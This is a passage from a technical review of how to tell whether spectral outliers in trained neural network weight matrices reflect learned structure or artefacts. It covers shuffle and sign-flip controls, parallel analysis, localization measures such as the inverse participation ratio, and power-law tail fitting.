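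If the outlier vanishes under sign randomization, it depended on how the signs were arranged. If it still survives all three shuffles, that suggests a mean offset or an uneven pattern. Surviving only the row-wise shuffle suggests row offsets, and surviving only the column-wise shuffle suggests column offsets. If the outlier survives none of the controls, the likely explanation is a spread pattern with balanced vectors. This result supports learned correlation most strongly.

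Shuffling the whole matrix and then randomizing the signs tests only whether extreme entries are sufficient to produce a heavy-tailed spectrum. Combining these two controls preserves only the magnitudes of the entries, so the extreme entry is the only one of the five causes in the table that remains.

A layer with several outliers is harder to interpret. A matrix with one heavy row and one heavy column has two outliers, and the row-wise and column-wise shuffles each leave one of them. If we checked only whether any outlier survived, these two results would suggest an extreme entry, until the global shuffle removed both outliers. Recording the number and positions of the outliers after each shuffle is therefore more informative than recording only whether any survived.

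### Parallel analysis

Statisticians faced a similar problem long before anyone examined neural network weights this way. Principal component analysis and the closely related factor analysis start with a table that has a row for each sample and a column for each variable, such as a row for each student and a column for each test. Statisticians want to know how many of the table's leading singular values reflect shared factors and how many could come from noise.

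In 1965 John Horn proposed an answer called parallel analysis. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes the method as simulating independent data with the same variances as the original variables, then keeping the leading components whose eigenvalues exceed the simulated ones. Horn compared each eigenvalue with the average of its simulated counterparts, while later users often chose the 95th percentile. In 1992 Andreas Buja and Nermin Eyuboglu replaced the simulated data with permutations of the real data, using the column-wise shuffle defined above. This shuffle suits data tables because variables often have different units and spreads, while the samples are usually interchangeable.

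The method became popular with almost no theory behind it. Dobriban later proved that it works if permuting leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged and reduces the largest singular value of the signal to nearly nothing. The permuted data then have the same largest singular value as the noise alone, so any component of the original data with a larger singular value is real. These two requirements conflict, because noise with more complicated structure is unchanged by fewer permutations, while destroying the signal may take many. Choosing between a global and a row-wise shuffle of weights involves the same trade-off.

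The proof also explains some entries in the table of causes. For a signal θuvᵀ, a column-wise shuffle permutes u separately in every column. This leaves the constant part of u unchanged, so a mean offset survives. If v has only one nonzero component, the signal occupies a single column, and permuting that column does not change its length, so a heavy column also survives. In Dobriban's simulations with 500 samples and 300 variables, the method worked well once a factor affected at least six variables.

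A very strong signal causes a different problem, known as shadowing. Permuting turns the signal into extra noise whose largest singular value is about θ(1/√N + 1/√M). For the pattern matrix, this is 100 × 0.095 = 9.5, which is small next to the 47 of the original noise. A signal ten times stronger would contribute about 95, raising the top singular value of the shuffled matrices enough to hide weaker components. In Dobriban's simulation, the method began to miss a factor of strength 6 (in units of the critical strength) when a second factor passed strength 25, and missed it consistently above 35.

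### Random signs under unequal noise

A column-wise shuffle allows columns to have different scales but assumes that all rows have the same scale. If the rows differ, permuting a column gives every position in it the column's average variance. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020) prove in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* that, as the matrix grows, the singular values of the permuted noise approach those of noise with these averaged variances. These singular values can be much smaller than those of the original noise.

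One of their examples resembles the heavy-row example, but with 250 heavy rows instead of one. It is a 500 × 800 matrix of pure noise, with variance 0.1 in half of the rows and 0.9 in the other half. The noisier rows alone make the largest squared singular value at least about 0.9(√250 + √800)² ≈ 1,750. After a column-wise shuffle, every entry has variance 0.5, and the largest squared singular value is only about 0.5(√500 + √800)² ≈ 1,280. Parallel analysis would find many components in this matrix, although it has none.

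To fix this, they randomize the signs. Random sign flips preserve the joint distribution of independent entries with symmetric distributions, even if every entry has a different variance. In an example with one true component and noise that varied across both rows and columns, column-wise shuffling selected eleven components and sign randomization selected one. In a series of simulations with progressively less even noise, only sign randomization and a method that first rescales the rows and columns found the right number of components throughout.

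For the method to work, sign flips must also destroy the signal, which requires u and v to be spread over many coordinates. Hong and colleagues measure this by multiplying the signal strength by the average of u's largest component and v's largest component. If this product tends to zero while the signal stays above the noise, the method finds the right number of components with probability tending to one. In their units, noise of the same shape as the pattern matrix has a largest singular value of 1.5, while the pattern has a strength of 3.16 and a product of 0.15. A single entry of 100 in the same noise has the same strength, but both of its vectors have a component equal to 1, so its product is 3.16. Sign randomization therefore removes the pattern but leaves the entry's outlier in place.

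They illustrate the difference on 5,000 quasar spectra measured at 1,081 wavelengths. When they compared each singular value with the one of the same rank from the randomized data, column-wise shuffling selected 133 components and sign randomization selected four. When they compared every singular value with the largest one from the randomized data, column-wise shuffling selected one component and sign randomization selected two. The first comparison selected far too many components under column-wise shuffling, and they suspect that shadowing hid a component in the second comparison.

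### Which guarantees carry over to weights

The guarantee against false alarms also holds in full for sign randomization. With T random draws and a cutoff at quantile q, Hong and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 − ⌊qT⌋/(T + 1), where ⌊qT⌋ is qT rounded down. Using the largest of 19 draws as the cutoff gives a bound of 5 per cent. Using the 95th percentile of 99 draws gives 6 per cent because of the rounding. The bound holds at any matrix size, as does the permutation p-value.

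Standard initial weights, which are independent with a symmetric distribution and one variance per layer, satisfy the null hypotheses of all four controls. Training then makes the entries depend on the data and on one another. In an ordinary fully connected network, whole rows or columns that correspond to hidden neurons remain exchangeable, because the numbering of those neurons is arbitrary. But permuting whole rows or columns leaves every singular value unchanged, so this symmetry cannot support a spectral test. Training therefore does not guarantee any of the four null hypotheses, and for trained weights they are assumptions to be tested.

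In a data table, we can often treat the samples as interchangeable and only the variables as different. In a hidden layer's weight matrix, the rows and columns both correspond to neurons, and either can have unequal scales. Of the four controls, only sign randomization allows for unequal scales in both, so it is the better default for testing whether the entries are correlated.

The theorems about finding the right number of components carry over less well because they assume a low-rank signal added to independent noise. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) found something close to this in a small image classifier, where most singular values still looked random after training and a few large ones held the learned information. A heavy-tailed layer may have no such division. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026)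 uses an MP edge to count outliers in attention layers, but describes the threshold as approximate because trained weights are not Gaussian and may have heavy-tailed spectra. A learned update also depends on the initial weights, so the signal and the noise are not independent.

Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, replaced the weights of several trained networks by their signs and found that the singular values closely matched those of random signs. Most weights had kept their initial sign. However, they pooled the singular values of many submatrices and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which detects outliers poorly, so the match does not rule out structure that sign randomization would remove. In the pattern matrix, for example, each entry has a 58 per cent chance of having the sign of its shift. Its matrix of signs therefore has an outlier near 7.5, against a bulk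 edge of 2.2, while the other 249 eigenvalues look random.

Sakai and Ichikawa also found that low-rank matrices approximate the sizes of the weights much better than the signs. This is weak evidence of learned structure in the sizes, because sizes are all positive and so have a large mean. Even for independent normal entries, a constant matrix accounts for 2/π, or 64 per cent, of the squared Frobenius norm of the matrix of sizes.

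### Shuffling within heads or blocks

An attention layer divides its queries, keys and values among several heads, each with its own block of rows or columns. Suppose a 768 × 768 query matrix has 12 heads of 64 rows each, and its entries are independent normal with standard deviation 2σ in one head and σ in the others. The eigenvalues of X then run up to about 7.8σ². A global shuffle gives all entries a variance of 1.25σ² and lowers the upper edge to 5.0σ². Shuffling only within each head leaves the edge at 7.8σ², so the heads' different scales are enough to explain the higher edge.

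The null hypothesis of a block shuffle is that the entries within each block are exchangeable, though the blocks may differ in mean, scale and tail. As the blocks shrink, the control preserves more of the matrix and becomes less able to detect structure. Using each row as a block gives the row-wise shuffle, and using single entries as blocks leaves the matrix unchanged. The blocks should follow the architecture, for example by matching the attention heads, because choosing them after looking at the matrix invalidates the p-value.

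*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the wiring of an insect larva's brain. One of its controls rewires the connections while preserving the number between each pair of 18 cell classes. If the rewired networks reproduce a property of the brain, the class structure is enough to explain it; otherwise, the property depends on the finer placement of connections within the classes.

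Sign flips can also be applied in blocks. When noise is correlated within known blocks, Hong and colleagues flip all the signs in a block together, which preserves that correlation and breaks up any pattern extending across blocks. In their simulations with blocks of 25 × 15 entries, this was the only method that found the right number of components at every level of correlation. The blocks must divide both the rows and the columns, because flipping complete rows leaves every singular value unchanged. Flipping a whole attention head in the query matrix, for example, would flip 64 complete rows.

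The order of the entries can matter too. In the first layer of an image classifier, weights attached to neighbouring pixels are often similar. *Resolving non-neutrality across scales in a hyperdiverse tropical forest* (2026) deals with the same kind of similarity in species counts on a map of forest plots. One of its null models shifts each species' row by a random distance, wrapping around at the end, which keeps the similarity between neighbouring plots but breaks the alignment between species. A second model also shifts the columns, leaving uncorrelated entries with the same skewed distribution as the data. According to the paper, the first model should have a wider spectrum than the MP law because it preserves spatial similarity. For weights, comparing the same two kinds of control could show how much of a first layer's spectrum comes from smoothness across pixels.

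### Gaussian surrogates

A Gaussian surrogate replaces the entries of the weight matrix with new ones instead of rearranging them. The new entries are independent and normal with mean zero, and entry (i, j) has standard deviation rᵢcⱼ/σ, where rᵢ, cⱼ and σ are the standard deviations of row i, column j and the whole matrix. The surrogate reproduces the row and column variances on average, but it has no correlations or heavy-tailed entries. If a spectral outlier appears in most surrogates, unequal row and column scales are enough to produce it.

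A single extreme entry can distort the estimated row and column variances. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an entry of 128σ raises the variance of its row and its column from σ² to 5σ². By the heavy-row formula, a row with k² = 5 produces an outlier at 5 × (1 + 1/4)σ² = 6.25σ², exactly where the entry's own outlier lies. The two positions agree for any matrix shape, because they depend only on how much the entry adds to the Euclidean length of its row or column. The surrogate would therefore have two outliers at 6.25σ², one from the row and one from the column, and we would wrongly attribute the original outlier to unequal scale. To avoid this when entries are nearly normal, we can estimate the standard deviation of each row or column by dividing its median absolute entry by 0.674, since one extreme entry hardly affects the median.

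Surrogates built with robust estimates complement sign randomization. If an outlier remains after sign randomization but does not appear in the surrogates, row and column scales do not explain it. It probably comes from individual large entries or a small block.

A related approach is to divide entry (i, j) by rᵢcⱼ/σ and then run an ordinary global shuffle. In the heavy-row example, this shrinks the heavy row to the usual scale and removes the outlier from the original spectrum. But the test then applies to the spectrum of the rescaled matrix rather than the original. Hong and colleagues found that rescaling the rows and columns of the quasar data increased the number of selected components from two or four to seven, probably because it revealed components that noise had hidden.

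### Keeping the singular values

The reverse control keeps the singular values and randomizes the singular vectors. It takes the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are the singular vectors and Σ holds the singular values, and replaces U and V with random matrices that have orthonormal columns. This control can test whether a property such as the distribution of the layer's entries or the network's accuracy depends on the singular vectors. It cannot test the spectrum itself, because the spectrum does not change.

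Shuffling a layer after applying the reverse control also shows what the shuffle would do if the same spectrum came entirely from spread-out directions. In the extreme-entry matrix, the reverse control spreads each of the three large entries over all 250,000 positions, typically contributing about 0.2 at each position, as much as the shifts in the pattern matrix. The three outlier eigenvalues stay near 11.3. A global shuffle of the new matrix then removes them, and the largest eigenvalue drops to about 2.5.

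Studies of trained networks have used the reverse control to measure performance and information. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a decoder could reconstruct a convolutional layer's input from its output. They compared random weights with matrices that combined trained singular values with random singular vectors, or the reverse. Copying the trained singular values lowered average recoverability in all 13 models, while copying the trained vectors raised it in 11. In ResNet50, copying the values changed average recoverability by −0.021 and copying the vectors changed it by +0.035, on a scale where 1 means perfect reconstruction. The fully trained layers differed from random ones by only −0.003, so the spectrum and the singular vectors can evidently have opposite effects that nearly cancel.

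In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) fixed the singular values of networks before training, so that training changed only the singular vectors. The fixed spectra had exponents α of 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20. They conclude that networks can generalise well with almost any average α, which would mean that networks can learn through their singular vectors alone. *Diffract* (2026) found something similar in a language model that had received further training on mathematical text. Restoring each attention head's singular values from before that training did not affect the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

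### Published comparisons

No published study of trained weights appears to compare how the four controls affect singular values. The work on correlation traps uses the global shuffle, and the studies of reverse controls measure things other than singular values.

*The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) reports the closest comparison. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 500 or 2,000 steps, shuffled the weights of heavily pruned versions, then resumed training and measured the final accuracy. Shuffling across the whole network or within each layer reduced accuracy to that of networks restarted from their initial weights. Shuffling each neuron's incoming or outgoing weights separately, which corresponds to the row-wise and column-wise controls, reduced accuracy as much as shuffling the whole layer, so preserving each neuron's set of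 weights did not help. Shuffling within each convolutional filter reduced accuracy slightly less, and exchanging only weights of the same sign within a filter reduced it much less.

However, the gentler shuffles also changed the weights less. At 500 steps, the standard deviation of the change was 0.143 for shuffles within layers, 0.092 within filters, and 0.049 within filters among weights of the same sign. Across all perturbations, including added noise, the size of the change predicted accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of about −0.7. How much accuracy survived may therefore depend less on what each shuffle preserved than on how much it changed the weights.

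This objection is weaker for the four spectral controls. If the row and column means are close to zero, each control changes the entries by a root-mean-square amount of about √2σ, regardless of the scales of individual rows and columns. Frankle and colleagues did not report singular values, so it is still unknown whether the row-wise, column-wise and global shuffles usually give similar spectra for real layers.

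## Tracing an outlier to an entry, a row, a column or a spread pattern

An outlier's singular vectors locate its cause more directly than the controls in the previous section, which do so indirectly, through the rearrangements that preserve the outlier. Each singular value s of W has a left unit vector u, with one component for each row of W, and a right unit vector v, with one for each column, that satisfy Wv = su. Together they contribute the matrix suvᵀ to W. Its entry in row i and column j is suᵢvⱼ, so an outlier's contribution is concentrated in the entries where uᵢ and vⱼ are both large in magnitude.

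### Measuring localization

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) of a unit vector is the sum of the fourth powers of its components, IPR(v) = Σⱼ vⱼ⁴. It equals 1 for a vector with a single nonzero component, 1/k for a vector spread evenly over k coordinates, and about 3/M for a random vector with M components. Physicists use the IPR to separate localized vectors from extended ones. As Baron explains, the IPR shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the matrix for extended vectors but not for localized ones.

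Martin and Mahoney use two related measures. The localization ratio, ‖v‖₁/‖v‖∞, is the sum of the absolute components divided by the largest of them. The participation ratio is ‖v‖₂/‖v‖₄, where ‖v‖₄ is the fourth root of the sum of the components' fourth powers. Both ratios fall towards 1 as a vector becomes more localized. For a unit vector, the participation ratio equals IPR^(−1/4), so it is the IPR on a different scale.

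| Unit vector of length 4,096 | IPR | Localization ratio | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nonzero coordinate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 equal coordinates | 0.05 | 20 | 2.1 |
| Random | 0.0007 | about 870 | 6.1 |
| Constant | 0.0002 | 4,096 | 8 |
| Outlier from an entry of 128σ | 0.56 | about 30 | 1.2 |

The last row continues the example of a 4,096 × 4,096 noise matrix with one entry of 128σ. The entry's column holds 0.75 of the squared length of the right singular vector, and noise spreads the other 0.25 over the remaining columns. The IPR is then 0.75² ≈ 0.56, because it sums fourth powers and the small components add almost nothing. They add much more to the localization ratio, which sums absolute values. With 16,384 columns and the same split, the localization ratio would double to about 60 and the IPR would still be 0.56. The IPR is therefore better for comparing layers of different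 sizes.

Papers define the IPR differently. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) multiplies it by the length of the vector, which gives 1 for a constant vector and 3 for a random one. Its 400 measurements, between 2.85 and 3.63, come from matrices of attention scores, not from weights. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Shihab, Akhter and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "inverse participation ratio" for (Σs²)²/Σs⁴, which measures how concentrated a matrix's squared singular values are and is small when a few singular values dominate. It would be about 2,040 for the matrix with the 128σ entry, almost the same as for pure noise, although the outlier's singular vectors are strongly localized.

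### The Porter–Thomas baseline

A matrix of independent Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation, so each of its singular vectors is equally likely to point in any direction. The components of such a vector are approximately normal, with mean zero and variance 1/M for a vector of length M. This is the Porter–Thomas distribution, which Porter and Thomas introduced in 1956 to describe nuclear reactions. *Data Field Theory* (2026) arrives at it another way, as the distribution with the most entropy among those compatible with a vector of unit length. Martin and Mahoney use the same argument. (They print the density with a factor of 1/2π, which should be 1/√(2π).)

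M × IPR is the kurtosis of the components measured about zero, which is 3 for a normal distribution. In a random vector it varies around 3 with a standard deviation of about √(24/M), or 0.08 when M is 4,096. A value of 3.5 would be hard to attribute to chance, and the 128σ entry produces a value of 2,300.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a vector's components can also compare it with the baseline. A single large component is only one of 4,096 and barely changes the cumulative distribution. The test detects it because the other components have to shrink to keep the vector's length at 1. For the entry of 128σ, the gap between the distributions is 0.16, far above the roughly 0.02 required at the 5 per cent level. An entry of 69σ is just large enough to produce a clear outlier, and the vector's component for that column accounts for only 0.14 of the squared length. The gap is then about 0.018, which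 the test can miss, although the IPR is still nearly 30 times the random value.

An outlier's vectors can also have an IPR below the baseline. Martin and Mahoney write that the vectors of spikes tend to be more localized than those of the bulk, but this depends on the spike. In the pattern matrix, every shift has size 0.2, so the components of the outlier's vectors are nearly equal in magnitude. M × IPR for the right vector is about 1.1, well below 3. Someone looking only for a high IPR would overlook this vector, although it is much less like a random vector than one with an M × IPR of 3.5.

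### Why both singular vectors are needed

An outlier at 6.25σ² appears both in the matrix containing the 128σ entry and in a noise matrix of the same size in which one column has √5 ≈ 2.24 times the usual scale. In both, one coordinate holds 0.75 of the squared length of the right singular vector, whose IPR is 0.56. We therefore cannot distinguish a single extreme entry from a heavy column of 4,096 unremarkable entries using only the eigenvalues and top eigenvector of X. The IPR of the left singular vector does differ, at 0.56 for the entry and 0.0007 for the column.

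| Left vector u | Right vector v | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Localized | Localized | One entry or a small block |
| Localized | Spread | A row |
| Spread | Localized | A column |
| Spread | Spread | A distributed pattern, or a mean offset if both vectors are nearly constant |

The table follows from the form of suvᵀ. If u has one large component and v has none, the contribution fills a row. If both have one large component, the contribution is concentrated at the entry where that row and column cross. In the previous section's heavy-row example, where one row had three times the usual scale, that row's component accounts for about 0.875 of the squared length of the left vector, and the right vector looks random. A nearly constant right vector would instead suggest that the row has an offset.

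The IPR cannot distinguish the two possibilities in the table's last row. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a mean offset of σ/32 and a balanced pattern of ±σ/32 shifts both give an M × IPR of about 1.9. The share along the constant direction distinguishes them because it is close to zero for the balanced pattern but not for the offset.

For a block, 1/IPR is a poor estimate of how many rows or columns are involved. The 20 × 20 block of ±10σ entries from the previous section holds only about 0.43 of the squared length of each vector. The IPR is about 0.026, so 1/IPR gives about 39 coordinates instead of 20. Listing the coordinates whose squared components are much larger than 1/M finds the block more reliably.

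### Each entry's share of a singular value

Because Wv = su and u has length 1, multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives uᵀWv = s. Written out, this is

s = Σᵢⱼ uᵢWᵢⱼvⱼ,

an exact division of the singular value among the entries of W. We can call uᵢWᵢⱼvⱼ/s the share of entry (i, j). The shares add up to 1, although some are negative. Adding them along row i gives uᵢ(Wv)ᵢ/s = uᵢ², since (Wv)ᵢ = suᵢ. Adding them down column j gives vⱼ² in the same way. A squared component of a singular vector is therefore the total share of a row or column.

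The outlier from the 128σ entry lies at 6.25σ², which corresponds to a singular value of √(4,096 × 6.25)σ = 160σ. The components of u and v at the entry's row and column both have magnitude √0.75, so the entry contributes 0.75 × 128σ = 96σ, a share of 0.6. Its row and column each have a total share of 0.75, which leaves 0.15 for the other entries in the row and 0.15 for those in the column. The remaining 0.10 is spread over the rest of the matrix. In the matrix with the heavy column, the largest single share is typically about 0.003. In the pattern matrix, no entry has a share much above 0.0001.

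An entry can cause the outlier even if its share is small. The entry of 69σ has a share of only about 0.075, but there would be no outlier without it. Near the threshold, the outlier's vectors are still mostly noise, so the noise contributes most of the sum.

The shares limit how far removing entries can lower the largest eigenvalue. If we set entries with a total share of q to zero, the new matrix W′ satisfies uᵀW′v = s(1 − q). The largest singular value of W′ is at least this large, because it is the maximum of uᵀW′v over all pairs of unit vectors. The largest eigenvalue is therefore at least λ(1 − q)². For example, if the 100 largest entries of a layer have a total share of 0.05 in an outlier at 6.25σ², removing them leaves an eigenvalue of at least 5.6σ², still far above an edge of 4σ². This shows, without recomputing the spectrum, that the outlier does not depend on those entries alone.

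### Zeroing the largest entries

When the total share is larger, the direct test is to sort the entries by absolute value, set the largest to zero, recompute the outliers, and continue down the list. With the 128σ entry, one step is enough. The largest eigenvalue drops from 6.25σ² to about 4σ², and the outlier is gone. (The bound above would have allowed a drop to 1σ², but the noise itself keeps the largest eigenvalue near the bulk edge.)

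Outliers with other causes shrink slowly as the largest entries are zeroed. In the row with three times the usual scale, zeroing the ten largest entries lowers the outlier from 10.1σ² to about 9.9σ². In the pattern matrix, zeroing the 1,000 largest of the 250,000 entries lowers it from 11.3σ² to about 10.5σ². These 0.4 per cent of the entries account for nearly 4 per cent of the pattern's strength, because large entries are more likely than small ones to have the same sign as their shift. A gradual decline under zeroing is therefore normal for a spread pattern and is not evidence that the large entries cause the outlier.

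Every outlier should be recorded at each step, not just the largest. In the extreme-entry matrix, zeroing the first of the three entries of 100 reduces the number of outliers from three to two but leaves the largest eigenvalue near 11.3, because the other two entries still produce outliers there. In the 20 × 20 block, each of the 400 entries has an average share of less than 0.1 per cent, so it is quicker to find the block's rows and columns from the singular vectors and set the whole block to zero at once.

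The same test works on an outlier that survives a global shuffle. Zeroing an entry before or after the shuffle gives the same matrix, so one can zero the suspected entries in the original matrix and then shuffle it repeatedly. If none of the shuffled matrices has an outlier, those entries were responsible. If outliers remain, more entries or a nonzero mean must be involved.

### Near-equal singular values

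If two singular values are equal, their singular vectors are not unique, because rotating the two left vectors and the two right vectors by the same angle gives another valid set. When the values are close but not equal, a little noise determines which combination of the vectors the computer returns.

This happens in the extreme-entry matrix. On their own, its three entries of 100 would produce eigenvalues that differ by about 0.05. But they are coupled, with a typical strength of 0.14, by the noise entries where one large entry's row crosses another's column. Because this coupling is larger than the 0.05 difference, each of the top three right vectors is usually spread over two or three columns, and its IPR is nearer 0.5 than the 0.95 that a single entry of 100 would give. The left vectors are spread over rows in the same way, and the result resembles a 3 × 3 block.

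To resolve this, treat the three vectors as a group. For each column, add up its squared components in all three right vectors. The total is about 0.97 for each of the three columns containing a large entry and small for every other column, however the vectors have mixed. The entry shares can also be combined, by computing

Σₖ uᵢₖWᵢⱼvⱼₖ / Σₖ sₖ,

where k runs over the group. Each of the three large entries has a combined share of about 0.3. The other six positions where their rows and columns cross have almost none, which rules out a block.

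### Mapping a shuffled vector back to the layer

The singular vectors of a shuffled matrix need one more step. Row 17 of a shuffled matrix contains entries from all over the layer, so a left vector concentrated on row 17 says nothing about the seventeenth neuron. Its components belong to rows that no longer exist in the original. The entries do have original positions, so the shares can go back through the permutation:

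```
perm = rng.permutation(W.size)
Ws = W.ravel()[perm].reshape(N, M)
U, S, Vt = np.linalg.svd(Ws, full_matrices=False)
share = np.outer(U[:, 0], Vt[0]) * Ws / S[0]
back = np.empty(W.size)
back[perm] = share.ravel()
back = back.reshape(N, M)
```

The array `back` holds each entry's share of the shuffled outlier at the entry's original position in the layer. In the 128σ example, the large entry has a share of 0.6. Most of the rest belongs to noise entries that happened to land in the same row or column after shuffling. These entries come from random positions in the layer and differ from shuffle to shuffle, so averaging `back` over about 20 shuffles preserves the 0.6 and shrinks the other shares. Summing the averaged shares along the layer's rows and columns then shows whether the responsible entries cluster in particular neurons, which the shuffled vectors cannot show.

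Prakash and Martin also use a WeightWatcher procedure to map shuffled outliers back to the original layer. They describe the shuffled outlier as only a diagnostic and base their account of what the network learned on the mapped outlier.

### Localization in trained networks

*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* compared singular vectors with the Porter–Thomas distribution in small networks trained on CIFAR-10 images and in pretrained versions of AlexNet and VGG19. In the fully connected layers, most vectors passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but those with the largest singular values failed and also had higher inverse participation ratios (IPRs). No vectors deviated when the weights stayed close to their initial values. When training changed the weights greatly, the vectors with the smallest singular values deviated as well.

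The paper interprets a high IPR as a sign of learned information, but its measurements cannot separate learned structure from extreme entries. It tested only the vectors on the shorter side of each matrix, which are the right vectors in the notation used here. A heavy row leaves the right vector looking random, and a heavy column gives it the same IPR as an extreme entry. The paper also averaged its results over 15 neighbouring vectors, so a single non-random vector lowers the average p-value only from 0.50 to 0.47. That drop is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.05 that *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* reports for averages of purely random vectors over the same window. The plots can therefore show a broad group of unusual vectors but not a lone outlier.

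*Boundary between noise and information* refined the test to account for the slight dependence between the components of a unit vector. In the first hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, about 146 of the 1,024 vectors (14.3 per cent) deviated. The deviations began at a singular value of 2.3, close to the upper end of the fitted MP curve, near 2. The same experiments showed that a vector can pass the test and still contain learned content. When some training labels were wrong, the network stored what it had memorized about them mainly in intermediate singular values, whose vectors looked random.

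*Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues more broadly that the heavy-tailed spectra of HTSR are a surface feature of Anderson localization, in which disorder confines waves to a small region. Extreme entries do produce roughly this kind of localization in the singular vectors, but a heavy tail could equally come from many distributed patterns of different strengths, whose vectors would all be spread out. Measuring the IPR of the left and right singular vectors throughout the tail of a trained layer would be a simple test.

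For transformers, *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) used a comparison that does not depend on localization. It measured how closely each layer's right singular vectors matched the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. In one layer of the language model BERT, vectors outside the MP range had overlaps above 0.5 with their best match, compared with about 0.12 expected for a random vector of the same length, 768. Vectors inside the range had much lower overlaps. An attention-output matrix of the Pythia model, whose whole spectrum lay within the MP range, showed no significant overlap. Overlap with these eigenvectors is better evidence of learning than a departure from the Porter–Thomas distribution, because there is no reason to expect a stray large weight to line up with the data.

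Learned directions in transformers can also be localized. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a list of several thousand numbers. If we store weights with outputs as rows, the query, key and value matrices have one column for each dimension of the stream, and the attention-output matrix has one row for each. A dimension with unusually large weights appears as a heavy column in the matrices that read from the stream and a heavy row in those that write to it.

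*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* found many such dimensions by flagging every row or column whose norm exceeded the average by four standard deviations. In LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 32 layers, dimension 2533 was flagged in all 32 query matrices, 12 key matrices and 13 output matrices. Dimension 1512 was flagged in all 32 output matrices but only three query matrices. The same dimension would not recur in so many layers by chance, so these rows and columns reflect something systematic in the trained model.

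It is less clear whether the flagged dimensions produce spectral outliers. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of pure noise, a row or column whose norm is four standard deviations above average is only about 4 per cent above it, but the norm must be at least 42 per cent above average to produce an outlier. Norms vary more in trained layers, so some of the flagged dimensions may well pass this threshold, but the paper does not report how localized the singular vectors are.

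*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied dimensions of the last layer that take extreme values for almost any input and found that in many models they push the output towards frequent words. Pythia-12B had 36 such dimensions out of 5,120. The paper decomposed the last MLP down-projection, the matrix that writes the final feedforward layer's results into the residual stream, and listed the components of its left singular vectors that were more than three standard deviations from the mean. Four of the seven listed components in the first vector fell on these dimensions, as did 25 of the 43 in the second. Fewer than one would be expected by chance in either vector.

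A random vector of length 5,120 would have about 14 components beyond three standard deviations. The second vector has three times as many, so its tails are heavier than the Porter–Thomas distribution's. The first has half as many, either because a few very large components inflated the standard deviation or because the vector is unusually even. Its IPR would distinguish between these explanations. We would also need the right singular vectors to tell whether the weights for these dimensions are large throughout or only in a few places.

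In LLaMA2-7B, the large weights seem to be individual entries. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) divided the largest value in each column of the model's weight matrices by the column's mean, and found the highest ratios in the down-projections of the second layer and the last two layers. If absolute values are used, this ratio is about 5 for a column of 4,096 normally distributed entries, whatever their scale. A high ratio therefore points to a few extreme entries within a column, and a column whose entries are all large would not stand out.

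No transformer study among these zeroed large weights and recomputed the spectrum, but *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* measured the effect of zeroing them on performance. In LLaMA-3-8B it zeroed all 883,337 query weights larger than four standard deviations. If the weights had been normally distributed, about 34,000 would have been that large. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.0 to 48.8 per cent. Zeroing 234,239 key weights by the same rule lowered it to 44.2 per cent, and zeroing 98,866 value weights lowered it to 61.2 per cent. The paper did not zero equal numbers of ordinary weights for comparison, so the effect of size alone is uncertain. Still, the model clearly needed the large weights. Most of them were probably far too small to produce an outlier individually, because a single weight in a query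 matrix of this size would have to be about 64 standard deviations to do so.

Prakash and Martin used the localization of the leading singular vector to select ten rows from the first layer of their digit classifier, each holding the incoming weights of one hidden neuron, and displayed them as images. The images looked like noise before the network generalized, were diffuse at peak accuracy, and were recognizable digits late in training, when test accuracy had fallen. The network had learned these shapes from its training data, even though the direction containing them was concentrated on a few neurons. Localization was also a weak guide to which correlation traps were harmful, and its usefulness varied between their experiments.

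## Comparing power-law tails before and after shuffling

Tracing outliers one at a time is practical when a layer has only a few. A heavy-tailed layer may have hundreds of eigenvalues above any plausible bulk edge, and researchers usually summarise them by the spectral exponent α. Comparing the α of the original matrix with the α of its shuffled copies can test the whole tail at once. However, a fitting program returns an exponent for any list of positive numbers, including the eigenvalues of pure noise.

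### Fitting the exponent

Suppose that n eigenvalues lie above a cutoff λ_min and that their density there is proportional to λ^(−α). The maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the α that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable, is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

The sum measures how far the tail extends above the cutoff on a logarithmic scale, so a longer tail gives a smaller α. It depends only on ratios of eigenvalues, so multiplying W by a constant does not change α.

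The standard method, from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), also chooses the cutoff. It tries each eigenvalue as λ_min, fits α to the eigenvalues above it, and keeps the cutoff that gives the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the tail and the fitted curve. Martin and Mahoney used this method in 2018, and WeightWatcher still does. The Hill estimator uses the same formula, but the user sets the cutoff by picking a number k, which makes λ_min the (k+1)-th largest eigenvalue. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel et al., 2025) reports that methods that adjust training layer by layer often use the Hill estimator instead because it has proved more reliable there.

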